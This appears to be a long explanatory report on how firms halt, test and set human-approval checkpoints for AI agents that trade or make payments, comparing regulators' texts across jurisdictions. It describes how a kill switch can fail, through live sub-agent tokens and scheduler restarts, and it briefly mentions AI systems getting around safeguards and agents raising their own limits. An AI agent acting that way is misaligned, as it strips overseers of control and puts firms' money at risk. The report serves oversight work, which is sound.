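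Access comes first because an agent that can still trade may replace each order as the desk cancels it. In practice the desk should start on the first three steps at once. Revoking access can also take longer than it appears to. Many systems give a program a token, a temporary digital pass that remains valid until it expires. If the firm disables an agent's account at 10:00 but a sub-agent has a one-hour token from 9:55, the sub-agent may be able to send orders until 10:55. *Stephen T independent response*, an individual's answer to the FSB's consultation, says, "Deactivating the agent while its tokens remain live is not deactivation." It proposes that firms set a time limit for the whole process, from the decision to full deactivation. No authority has to accept the proposal, but a firm can measure how long its own process takes against such a limit.

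An order can also trade while the cancel message is on its way, so the desk has to compare its own records with the exchange's and the broker's before it knows what the fund holds. Article 17 of RTS 6 requires firms to make this comparison, and to do it in real time if the other parties supply real-time data.

Unfinished payments need more care. Suppose the manufacturer's agent is working through 40 supplier payments of €9,000 each when the treasurer halts it. The bank has released 25, 14 are in the queue, and the agent sent one without receiving a confirmation. If the agent later restarts from the top of the list, it will pay 25 suppliers twice, at a cost of €225,000. The treasurer should therefore rebuild the list from the bank's records, not the agent's log. She also has to ask the bank about the unconfirmed payment, because sending it again might pay the supplier twice and dropping it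 might leave an invoice unpaid.

This matches the idea of "trusted recovery" in the DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a research paper from Dubai's financial regulator and a Cambridge initiative. Trusted recovery means restoring an operation with confidence in its identities, systems, data and transaction records, whereas ordinary recovery may restore only the service. For example, a treasurer who restarts her agent before she knows which suppliers it has paid has restored only the service. The paper is explicitly not guidance.

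The handover works only if someone can still do the work. The FSB mentions the ability to continue a service manually if an outside AI provider fails, and a firm needs the same ability when it halts its own agent. If nobody in the accounts department has prepared a supplier payment for a year, the named person may have the list and the authority but not know how to prepare one.

A firm can model the restart on the throttle in RTS 6, which only a designated member of staff can reset. Neither the agent nor the scheduling software that starts it each morning should have permission to restart it after a halt. If the firm has changed the agent's instructions or model to fix the fault, it also needs to repeat the tests and sign-off for a changed algorithm. The agent can then resume with a person approving each order until it has run without faults for a while. *Global financial watchdog calls for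 more human oversight of agentic AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that the FSB's final report called for clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval. A recent halt is an obvious candidate for such a trigger.

If an attacker caused the fault, restarting the same system may let the attacker back in. In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) asked how key firms should prepare to recover from cyber attacks. She asked whether they should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild core systems quickly from "bare metal", meaning machines with nothing installed. She put these as questions for authorities and announced no requirement.

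### When stopping does harm

A halt leaves a firm with whatever positions it has at that moment, and they may be riskier than the ones it started with. Suppose a dealer buys $10 million of shares from a client, and its agent sells index futures to protect against a fall in the market. If someone halts the agent after it has sold $4 million of futures, $6 million of the shares have no protection, and a 2% fall in the market would cost the dealer $120,000 on them. Cancelling every open order would remove the futures orders that were reducing the risk. Article 12 lets the firm cancel "any or all" orders, so the desk can leave the futures orders in place if it trusts them. Otherwise a trader has to take over the hedge immediately.

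Halting a payment agent can make the firm's payments late. The 14 queued payments might include the month's wages, or a payment to a supplier that will stop deliveries tomorrow if it isn't paid. The American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* quotes a specialist, Meghji, who warned that taking an AI system offline in the middle of payments without a fallback is "its own operational incident". He recommended graduated controls: the firm first slows the system down, then narrows what it may do, then requires human approval, and finally stops it completely. The FSB's definition of a kill switch also covers such partial stops.

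In the share sale, the trader might first limit the agent to one order every ten minutes, then cut each order to 1,000 shares, and then approve each order herself. These steps suit an agent that is performing poorly but still doing roughly what it should, not one that repeats an error at high speed or that an outsider may control. At Knight's average rate of loss, spending two minutes on each of these three steps could have cost about $60 million. The person on duty should be free to stop the agent completely without trying them first.

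No kind of stop can reverse a settled payment. The switch controls the manufacturer's systems and perhaps its connection to its bank, but the money is now at another bank, where neither the manufacturer nor its bank has authority. The manufacturer's bank can request a recall, but the receiving bank may need its customer's consent to return the money. In the earlier example, the switch protects at most the €126,000 in the queue, because the €225,000 has already been paid. A short delay before release would give the treasurer more time to use the switch, but it would also reduce the speed she wanted from instant payments.

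A halt that is right for one firm can hurt the market if many firms halt at once. During the US flash crash of May 2010, many firms' automated systems paused at about the same time, and some shares briefly traded at one cent because hardly anyone was still offering to buy. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the main share index future for five seconds, which stopped everyone in that market together, and the future's price began to recover afterwards. The DFSA paper says that in cyber defence, too, actions that each protect one institution can together worsen disruption.

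Agents could make such moments more common if they react in similar ways to the same trigger. Breeden said that the Bank of England was working with the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bundesbank on experimental simulations to find which features of agents lead to herding. The work could also explore whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a collapse. Before using one, someone would have to determine whether the cause was faulty models or an ordinary panic.

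### Testing the switch

Firms seem to know that they are poorly prepared to stop an agent. In a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US banking professionals, about 72% named either kill-switch protocols or reporting AI failures to regulators as the area where they felt least prepared, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Kill switches accounted for 34.35%, or 79 people, according to Stephen T. The survey measured how prepared respondents felt, not how many banks have a kill switch, although American Banker's headline presented the result as 72% of banks lacking both.

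RTS 6 requires firms to review and test their business continuity arrangements every year, including the policy for using the kill switch and the procedures for shutting down an algorithm. Yearly testing is too infrequent for an agent that gains new tools every few months. The firm should also repeat the test whenever it gives the agent a new login, connects a new venue or bank, or lets the agent use sub-agents.

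A good drill takes place in a copy of the live systems, with simulated money, and starts without warning. The organisers make the agent misbehave while it has open orders at two exchanges, a sub-agent at work and a payment awaiting confirmation. They then time each stage. In this invented example, the firm fails:

| Stage | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alert reaches someone who may halt the agent | 1 minute | 6 minutes, because the first person on the list had left the firm |
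| All access ends after the decision | 30 seconds | 41 minutes, because a sub-agent's token stayed valid |
| Open orders cancelled | All 14 | 12, because the switch did not cover the second exchange |
| List of positions and payments agrees with outside records | 15 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Agent stays off until a designated person restarts it | Yes | No, because scheduling software restarted it after 5 minutes |

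The firm might have counted the drill as a success if it had only checked whether the button worked, since the agent did stop and most of its orders disappeared. The failures involving the token and the scheduling software are the most serious, because staff would have believed the agent was off while it or a sub-agent could still trade. The firm should fix both and repeat the whole drill before the agent is used again.

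The test also needs to end safely. In October 2011, ten months before its collapse, Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery test with artificial data. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using that data to generate automatic price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and restricted the system involved, but the SEC found that it never broadly considered whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

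## What each authority now expects of firms that use AI agents

A firm that trades by algorithm in Europe must be able to stop the algorithm. In 2025 and 2026, most authorities said that firms may decide whether an AI agent also needs a person's approval before it places an order or releases a payment, and that firms are responsible for the result. None of the texts on agents discussed here requires a person to approve every action. The strictest requirements for human approval are in older rules, whose drafters did not have agents in mind.

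The texts also cover fewer businesses than their titles suggest. In the share sale, the portfolio manager probably works for an investment adviser regulated by the SEC, so FINRA's texts apply to her broker, not to her. The manufacturer that pays its suppliers is not a financial firm, so the regulators' expectations apply to its bank, though its treasurer can still use their ideas.

### United States: suggestions about agents, rules about supervision

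FINRA's oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, lists risks of AI agents that include "acting autonomously without human validation and approval" and going beyond the authority that the user gave or meant to give. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to put a human in the loop, how to track what the agent does, and how to restrict it. FINRA treats missing approval as a risk for the firm to manage. A brokerage firm does not break a rule merely by letting an agent trade unattended, but it must still show that its supervision is reasonably designed.

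FINRA adds that firms may need supervisory processes specific to an agent's type and scope. A firm would have trouble defending one short AI policy that covers both an agent that summarises research and an agent that sends orders.

Two older FINRA rules require more human involvement than anything FINRA has written about agents. Rule 3110 requires firms to have procedures for a registered principal (a supervisor who has passed a FINRA examination) to review their securities transactions and record the review in writing. The review can focus on riskier transactions and take place after the trade. Rule 3260 covers discretionary accounts, in which the firm chooses trades for the customer, and requires a designated supervisor to promptly approve each discretionary order in writing.

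Suppose a customer gives a brokerage firm written authority over a $50,000 account, and the firm's agent makes twelve trades in one day. On a plain reading of Rule 3260, a supervisor has to approve each trade promptly. She can do so after the trades are made, so she can catch a bad pattern but can't prevent the first bad trade. If the customer instead connects their own agent to an ordinary account, the firm exercises no discretion and the rule does not apply. Neither FINRA's chapter on generative AI nor Ruppert's January observations mention Rule 3260. A firm that wants to offer trading by agents should therefore determine who is exercising discretion before it works out how many supervisors it needs. It could also ask FINRA.

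In July 2023, the SEC proposed requiring brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in their use of predictive technology to steer investors. The proposal would not have required anyone to approve a trade, and the SEC withdrew it in June 2025. In their priorities for the 2026 fiscal year, the SEC's examiners planned to check whether firms have adequate policies to monitor or supervise their use of AI, including in trading.

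This makes the firm's own written policy important. SEC rules require an investment adviser to adopt compliance policies and implement them. If the portfolio manager's firm has a policy that a person approves every order, but she approves only the overall plan, an examiner can object to the gap without deciding how much approval an agent needs. Firms should not promise more human review than they carry out.

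In December 2024, CFTC staff issued an advisory reminding exchanges, clearing houses, futures brokers and fund operators that their existing duties apply when they use AI. It created no new duties and did not specify any point at which a person must approve a futures order.

From 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, expected banks to have their models validated by people independent of the developers. In April 2026, these agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with a version that excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology was new and changing fast. The new guidance therefore covers a bank's conventional credit model but not an agent that can release payments, although the bank's general duty to operate safely still applies to the agent. Until the agencies issue guidance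 for agents, a bank could reasonably apply the central principle of the 2011 guidance, "effective challenge", which meant critical review by people with enough knowledge and independence to force a change.

### United Kingdom: a named manager answers for the agent

British regulators have written more about AI agents than American regulators have, but their most binding rules are in the Senior Managers Regime, which dates from 2016 and covers people. Under the regime, a firm assigns responsibility for its key areas to named individuals, whom the regulators must approve. If the firm breaks a rule in one manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban that manager, but it must prove that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The regime does not list those steps, so it contains no requirement to approve orders or payments. A related part requires firms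 to certify that whoever approves the deployment of a trading algorithm is fit for the job.

A case that did not involve AI illustrates what "reasonable steps" can mean for technology. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which left many unable to use their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank obtained enough assurance from its main supplier that the supplier was ready. A manager who relies only on an AI company's own test results for a payment agent is taking a similar risk.

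The regime covers banks, insurers and most investment firms, but not companies that hold only a payment or electronic money licence. Some of the firms most likely to offer payment agents therefore have duties as firms but no senior manager who is personally accountable under the regime.

#### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, a departing senior official, to look at how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published in July, drew on 140 written submissions. It contains recommendations to the FCA and does not bind firms. The review followed criticism of the regulators by members of Parliament, according to Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026).

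Mills describes five levels of autonomy by what the person does in each. The table applies them to the share sale and gives his view of how well the Senior Managers Regime works at each level.

| Level and human role | In the share sale | Senior managers' accountability, according to Mills |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The software summarises trading volumes when the portfolio manager asks | Clear |
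| 2. Collaborator | She and the software draw up the schedule together | Clear |
| 3. Consultant | The software recommends a schedule and she decides | Clear, but people may need to challenge the output effectively |
| 4. Approver | The agent prepares the orders and she authorises them | Clear, but oversight is harder |
| 5. Observer | The agent sells within her mandate and she watches | Clear, but harder to exercise, and human control is hard to evidence |

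Level 4 resembles pre-execution approval, but Mills has the person sign off "key steps", so other steps could go ahead without approval. He sees the regime under some strain even at this level. A firm that approves an agent's orders has a signature for each one, but the senior manager must still be able to show that the person signing understood what the agent had prepared. Mills writes that human oversight is "not a simple safeguard", because reviewers may have too much to review or too little information, or may trust the output too readily. He wants firms to decide where they need approval, what the reviewer should see and how to record a challenge.

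At level 5, accountability remains clear in the review's table, but he warns in the text that the regulator may be unable to identify who was in fact responsible. Both can be true. The statement of responsibilities names the head of trading whatever the agent does, but if an outside company changed the model on Monday and the agent misbehaved on Tuesday, she may have had no real chance to prevent it. A fine for failing to take reasonable steps would then be hard to justify, unless she should have arranged to hear about model changes in advance.

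No firm that responded to Mills wanted to replace the regime, but firms asked for clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps when software acts with more autonomy. Mills recommends that the FCA provide this guidance and lead work on a framework for authorising and identifying agents and for holding someone accountable for them. He doubts that full autonomy would fit British regulation or public opinion. When the FCA uses AI in its own supervision, he recommends that people remain in charge of challenging firms and deciding when to intervene.

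#### The FCA's texts of October and November 2026

The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in AI on 19 October 2026 and updated them on 1 December. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The Consumer Duty is a binding set of FCA rules that require firms to seek to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Latham & Watkins expects supervisors to examine firms' use of AI more closely, and advises firms to compare each of their uses with the examples and have evidence ready.

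But David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought the October findings shed little light on what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Examples do have this weakness, because a firm whose arrangement falls between a good example and a poor one has to guess which a supervisor will think it resembles.

The FCA followed on 24 November with a page on agentic AI, addressed to regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), firms are responsible for agents they buy as well as those they build. They should also be able to show that they understand how much autonomy an agent has, what risks this creates, and what controls they need to manage those risks in real time and under stress.

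To prepare for such questions about the share sale, a British firm should know whether the agent may choose its own prices and timing, and whether the agent can trade when the portfolio manager is away. It should also know what the agent does if the market falls 7% in an hour, which it can find out only by testing. The firm could control these risks by requiring approval before orders are executed, or by having the order system enforce a mandate while someone who can halt the agent monitors it. The FCA does not say that either approach is better.

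The FCA's separate guidance for consumers takes the same approach. It describes both approving individual transactions and letting an agent act within preset limits, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator wants clear limits on agents to protect consumers. Since the guidance includes preset limits as an option, the FCA probably does not think that agents are safe only when consumers approve each transaction.

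Albu reports that the FCA asked firms that receive instructions from an agent to consider whether they should accept payments it instructs, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. A bank may therefore refuse these payments. The FCA also warned that calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for a licence, and that it will use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary. An app that only compares savings accounts may not need authorisation today, but it could need it after an update that lets it move the money.

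The page came after a statement on personal AI agents from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together the FCA and the British regulators for competition, communications and data protection. British regulators were blunter about responsibility in a foresight paper on agents. According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, none of them would accept "my agent did it" as a defence.

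The PRA relies on general guidance for banks. Under its statement on model risk management, SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, it expects banks to keep an inventory of their models, have them validated independently and monitor them in use. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard calls the statement a live supervisory expectation "with enforcement bite". The PRA defines a model broadly enough to include methods with qualitative outputs, so a bank would find it hard to argue that an agent built on a language model is not covered. But the statement applies in full only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate capital, which leaves out many smaller banks. It also does not specify when a person must approve a payment.

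### European Union: the AI Act mostly misses trading and payments

Among the jurisdictions discussed here, only the EU has a general AI law with a detailed article on human oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny), override the output and stop the system. Firms that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

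Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, which the Act defines by their use. The two financial uses on the list are assessing individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. Agents that sell a fund's shares or pay a manufacturer's suppliers are not on the list. Article 14 would apply to an agent that decides how much a consumer may borrow and then pays out the loan, but only because of the credit decision.

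The European Commission can add uses to the list, but only in areas the list already covers. One of those areas is access to essential private services, which might include a payment service for consumers but probably not a fund's share trading.

The duties for listed uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027. The delay does not affect firms whose agents only trade or pay invoices.

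Even for credit scoring, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision. The Act requires this only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police. EU lawmakers could therefore have required approval of each action in finance, but chose not to.

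The financial authorities have mostly referred firms to existing law. ESMA's May 2024 statement on the use of AI in investment services for retail clients explains duties that already bind firms under MiFID II. In it, ESMA warned against relying too heavily on AI at the expense of human judgement, and held that a firm's management body remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. ESMA's February 2026 briefing on algorithmic trading is more useful for setting up checkpoints because it covers limits, testing and overrides.

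The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes technical standards for banks and payment firms, compared the AI Act with EU banking and payments law in November 2025. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. The EBA focused on credit scoring, where the Act affects banks most, and offered little guidance on payment agents. Payment firms in the EU must also comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025 and requires financial firms to manage risks from their technology and its suppliers. That law would cover an agent's outages and security failures, but other rules govern the approval of individual payments.

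### Asia, Australia and Canada

Singapore's MAS proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. They would apply to every financial institution in the country and cover AI agents as well as older kinds of AI. A firm would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it. The firm would then apply controls, including human oversight, in proportion to that rating. A payment agent that acts alone would score high on reliance, because no person reviews its decision before it pays. Firms would have twelve months to adapt once the guidelines are final. Breaking a MAS guideline is not an offence, but MAS can consider how well a firm follows its guidelines when it assesses the firm's risk.

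Hong Kong's regulators have asked for human review of some uses of generative AI. In August 2024 the HKMA told banks to keep a person in control of decisions during the early stage of using generative AI with customers. In November 2024 the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), which regulates brokers and fund managers, issued a circular on generative AI language models that treats investment recommendations, advice and research for clients as high-risk uses. For these uses, the SFC expects a person to check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client.

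The SFC requires something close to pre-execution approval, but for recommendations to clients rather than for trades. Suppose a Hong Kong broker's agent writes to a client that a share looks cheap and, if the client agrees, buys it. The circular requires a person to review the message before the client receives it. It doesn't require the same review of the order, although the client's agreement serves as approval in this case. If the client has instead authorized the broker to trade without asking, there may be no recommendation to review, so the agent would have more freedom but get less human review. The broker's ordinary duties to supervise trading would still apply.

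Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, relies on CPS 230, a binding standard on operational risk that has been in force since July 2025. It requires banks, insurers and pension funds to keep their critical operations running within tolerances set by their boards, and to manage the suppliers they depend on. Payments are among a bank's critical operations, so a bank has reason to work out how it would make payments after halting an agent. The standard does not cover whether a person should approve those payments.

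Unlike the American agencies, Canada's banking supervisor explicitly covers AI and machine learning in its revised guideline on model risk, E-23, which takes effect in May 2027. A bank that operates in both countries may find it simplest to apply the Canadian process to its agents everywhere.

IOSCO has focused on helping supervisors. Its 2021 guidance asks regulators to consider requiring firms to designate senior managers to oversee AI, and in 2026 it published a toolkit for supervising AI. The toolkit does not bind firms, but examiners could use it, as they could the FSB's practices. Mills observes that neither IOSCO nor the FSB is yet trying to set comprehensive standards.

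### Why regulators have avoided detailed rules

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told the British Parliament's Treasury Committee that the regulator did not intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules", according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025). The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that she also told Reuters that everyone recognised new risks from agents, mainly because of how fast they can act. She believed the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty already covered those risks.

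Regulators show this restraint partly because they want the same duty to apply whatever tool a firm uses. FINRA describes its rules as technologically neutral, and the FCA takes the same approach to AI. A firm then can't escape a duty by renaming its software. Mills notes that suppliers already call older systems with little real autonomy "agentic", so a rule that depended on the label would catch some harmless software and miss some that could do harm.

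Speed of change is another. More than 20 frontier models came out while Mills was working on his review. He cites research by METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, on the length of software tasks that the best models can complete by themselves about half the time. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. A rule proposed in 2024 that required people to check an agent after every ten minutes of work would have been out of date before an ordinary consultation ended.

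The FCA also has an economic motive, because it has a secondary objective to support the growth and international competitiveness of the British economy. Mills argues that clear expectations would attract investment. The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* backs the existing approach over new regimes for AI. It says the main problem is that the regulators' support needs to be more accessible, consistent and practical. Firms told Mills much the same, but they seldom ask for stricter rules, so their agreement is weak evidence that none are needed.

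In January 2026, the Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a wait-and-see approach that could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It wanted the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on how much assurance senior managers need about the AI they are responsible for. It also called for stress tests built around AI. According to LawFuel's article, firms had found it hard to apply general rules to new uses of AI. The FCA met the deadline with its October examples, but Rundle's complaint suggests that at least some of the lawyers who advise firms don't think the examples are comprehensive.

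The regulators' reasons are good against rules about models but much weaker against rules about actions. A rule that a person must approve any payment to a new bank account would not become outdated with each new model, because whether the account is new does not depend on how capable the agent is. RTS 6 shows that rules can be written this way, since its five-second limit for alerts has outlasted several generations of trading software. The difficulty is choosing numbers that suit every firm. A €20,000 payment might be the largest a small shop makes all year but one of thousands a car manufacturer makes in a day. A regulator could therefore require every firm to set and justify its own approval triggers, which would be more definite than asking firms to consider where people should be involved.

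### The texts compared

The table sorts the texts by what they require of the firm before or after an agent acts. It leaves out the international bodies. Where a rule predates AI agents, the entry follows its ordinary wording, which a regulator could interpret differently.

| Human approval | Text | Firms covered | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of each action | FINRA Rule 3260, for discretionary orders; approval may follow the order | US brokerage firms | Binding |
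| Of some actions | RTS 6, for orders that the firm's own controls have blocked | EU and UK firms that trade by algorithm | Binding |
| Of some actions | SFC circular (2024), for high-risk AI output before it reaches clients | Hong Kong brokers and fund managers | Supervisory expectation |
| Of some actions | HKMA circular (2024), for early use of generative AI with customers | Hong Kong banks | Supervisory expectation |
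| Firm decides | FINRA's 2026 oversight report | US brokerage firms | Suggestions |
| Firm decides | Senior Managers Regime | Most UK financial firms, but not those with only a payment or e-money licence | Binding |
| Firm decides | FCA texts of October and November 2026 | UK regulated firms; the November page also addresses technology providers | Explanation of existing duties |
| Firm decides | MAS guidelines, as proposed in 2025 | All financial institutions in Singapore | Guidance, once final |
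| Firm decides | AI Act, Article 14, for credit scoring and for life and health insurance | Makers and users of these systems in the EU | Binding, with an agreed start in December 2027 |
| Nothing specific | AI Act, for trading and supplier payments | No duty under Article 14 | None |
| Nothing specific | ESMA statement (2024) | EU firms serving retail investors | Explanation of existing duties |
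| Nothing specific | SEC examination priorities for 2026 | US brokers, advisers and others | Notice of what examiners will check |
| Nothing specific | CFTC staff advisory (2024) | US futures and swaps firms | Reminder of existing duties |
| Nothing specific | US model risk guidance (2026), which excludes agents | US banks | Guidance |
| Nothing specific | PRA statement SS1/23 | UK banks that use their own capital models | Guidance |
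| Nothing specific | APRA standard CPS 230 | Australian banks, insurers and pension funds | Binding |
| Nothing specific | Canadian guideline E-23 | Canadian banks, insurers and others | Guidance, from May 2027 |

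## Choosing which actions need a person's approval

Regulators mostly let firms decide which of an agent's actions a person must approve, so each firm has to sort the actions into those the agent may take automatically, those that need approval, and those it may never take. Suppose a large British insurer has a treasury agent that proposes 6,000 payments a day to the garages, builders and hospitals that deal with its customers' claims. The treasurer wants people to review only the dangerous ones.

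### Automatic, approval required or forbidden

The treasurer should begin with everything the agent is able to do, which is often more than anyone has asked of it. A login that lets the agent send payments may also let it add payees or raise a payment limit. For each action, she estimates how much a mistake could cost and whether anyone could reverse it. Her first list might look like this:

| Action | Group | Reason |
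|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to an approved claim | Automatic | No money moves |
| Pay a known account, within all limits | Automatic | Each possible loss is small |
| Pay more than £250,000 | Approval required | One mistake would be expensive |
| Make the first payment to a new account | Approval required | Fraudsters often supply new account details |
| Add a payee or change its bank details | Forbidden | The agent could redirect every later payment |
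| Raise its own limits or approve its own payments | Forbidden | The agent would control its own checks |
| Delete payment records | Forbidden | Nobody could reconstruct what happened |

An action forbidden to the agent may still be part of an employee's job. When a garage changes banks, an employee phones it on a number the insurer already had and enters the new details with her own login. If the agent could prepare such changes for approval, a busy reviewer might accept a false one along with the day's payments.

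The insurer should block actions in the forbidden group by removing the agent's permission to take them. An instruction such as "never add a payee" works only while the agent follows it, and The Express Tribune reports that a series of incidents has made policymakers worry about AI systems getting around safeguards. Actions not on the list should also be forbidden until someone has assigned them to a group. If an update to the payment software adds a way to schedule recurring payments, the agent may be able to use it the next morning, and a single approval could then start payments that continue for years.

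On 4 November 2026, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) gave its examiners a framework for this kind of assessment. The framework (OCC, 2026) covers "super intelligence", the OCC's new term for AI, and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance on models left out. The OCC suggests that a bank may rate risk by the possible consequences, how much agency it gives the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. A simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could then be rated riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafting.

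Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other factors a bank may consider, including whether it can reverse a decision and how broad the agent's permissions are. Before deployment, the bank may also write down what the agent is not designed to do and when its actions may need human review. The law firm notes that the framework sets no requirements or expectations for banks, but it still indicates what an examiner may ask. A bank with a table like the treasurer's would already have most of the answers.

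### What the FSB proposed in June and changed in October

The FSB drew similar boundaries in its consultation report of 10 June 2026. It described firms that define which actions are prohibited for an agent and which need human approval, such as high-risk actions and steps outside the scope that people first gave it. For agents that execute financial transactions, especially with customers' money, it listed these controls:

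- approval by one person, or by two, for transactions above a certain value
- no direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment
- an audit trail of the agent's transactions.

The FSB did not suggest a value or say how the first two controls fit together. In practice, they can work quite differently. With a value threshold, the agent is connected to the payment system, which sends most payments and holds the large ones. Without direct access, the agent can only prepare a file of payments for an employee to submit to the bank.

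Removing the agent's access means that no money leaves until a person acts. This usefully prevents the agent from sending money at three in the morning or after someone has tried to halt it. But an employee who uploads one file with 6,000 payments may have looked only at the total, so the insurer would still need rules to pick out the payments that someone should examine.

Requiring two approvers protects the insurer if one of them is careless or dishonest, but much less if both rely on a summary that the agent wrote. Suppose the agent misreads an invoice for £26,000 as one for £260,000 and shows the wrong figure in the summary. Both people could then approve the wrong amount, so at least one of them should open the invoice.

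#### What respondents wanted

Bank associations from the United States, Germany and Spain, AI companies and private individuals responded to the consultation (FSB, 2026). GFMA (2026), the global trade body for financial markets, asked for a proportionate, technology-neutral text based on principles. JPMorganChase wrote that it was adapting its governance to agents. It listed practices including "escalation boundaries for higher-risk actions", limits on the authority it delegates, and controls that apply while the agent runs, and described them as broadly in line with the FSB's ideas. Stephen T, the individual who wanted time limits for deactivating an agent, asked the FSB to turn aspirations into controls that an examiner could test.

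GFMA's objection to prescribing a number is reasonable, because a £250,000 threshold may suit the insurer, but a small broker might never make a payment that large. But if the rules contain only principles, the broker could adopt the same threshold and truthfully say that it has an approval trigger. An examiner can find this problem without prescribing a figure by asking why the firm chose its threshold and how many actions it sent to a person last month. If it sent none, the threshold is probably too high.

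#### The final report

The final report of 15 October recommends risk-based approval triggers and more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses, according to The Express Tribune. The FSB attributed the changes to feedback on the draft, financial institutions' growing interest in agents, and the particular risks and controls that agents involve.

The practices remain voluntary. DIGIT reports that larger institutions, and those using AI in critical functions, may need more extensive safeguards than small firms with low-risk uses. So the insurer should have triggers and be able to explain them, but it chooses the amounts. GFMA's members kept their flexibility on the figures, and the FSB partly accommodated people who wanted something testable.

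The final report also introduces "least agency", according to *全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report based on an analysis by the law firm Skadden. Under this principle, a firm gives an agent only the permissions and access its task requires. The June draft already recommended "least privilege" for agents, which limits permissions in much the same way. Least agency implies that the treasury agent's forbidden group should be large. For example, an agent that pays invoices doesn't need to open customers' medical files, even if one login covers both systems.

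In its June draft, the FSB described firms that adapt their human resources controls to agents, treating them as "synthetic employees". In the final report, the FSB dropped this idea and instead asked firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may understand a goal differently from the people who set it, according to The Express Tribune.

An insurer may let a clerk approve larger payments after a year of good work, because the care she took over £5,000 is a fair guide to how she will treat £50,000. An agent's record is a weaker guide to how it will handle a different kind of payment. An agent whose goal is to pay every invoice by the due date may correctly pay 100,000 routine ones, then pay a builder's disputed invoice because the date has arrived. A clerk would know to hold that payment back. The insurer should therefore relax an approval trigger only for the kinds of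 payment on which it has tested the agent, however long the agent has been running.

The comparison between agents and employees is still partly useful. Like an employee, an agent should have its own identity, someone responsible for it, and no access after its work ends.

### A £250,000 trigger on 6,000 payments

An approval trigger based on value is the easiest to explain and to build. The treasurer sets hers at £250,000, and the agent's 6,000 daily payments divide like this:

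| Size of payment | Payments a day | Highest possible total | Does a person approve them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under £10,000 | 5,400 | Just under £54 million | No |
| £10,000 to £250,000 | 540 | £135 million | No |
| Above £250,000 | 60 | No maximum | Yes |

People approve 60 payments, or 1% of the total, and the other 5,940 go out without approval. The 5,400 smallest payments alone could total nearly £54 million a day if each were £9,999. Including the middle group, up to about £189 million a day could go out without approval.

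Actual payments would be well below those maximums. If the small payments average £1,500, the middle ones £60,000 and the large ones £900,000, the three groups total £8.1 million, £32.4 million and £54 million a day. By approving only the large payments, people would review 1% of the payments and 57% of the money, which is a good use of their time. The other £40.5 million would still go out each day without anyone reviewing it.

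The possible maximum matters because an agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times. If it pays every small invoice twice, the insurer loses £8.1 million in one day, assuming average amounts, and no single payment comes near the trigger. If it misplaces a decimal point and pays ten times too much on invoices of about £900, each payment is about £9,000, which is still below the trigger.

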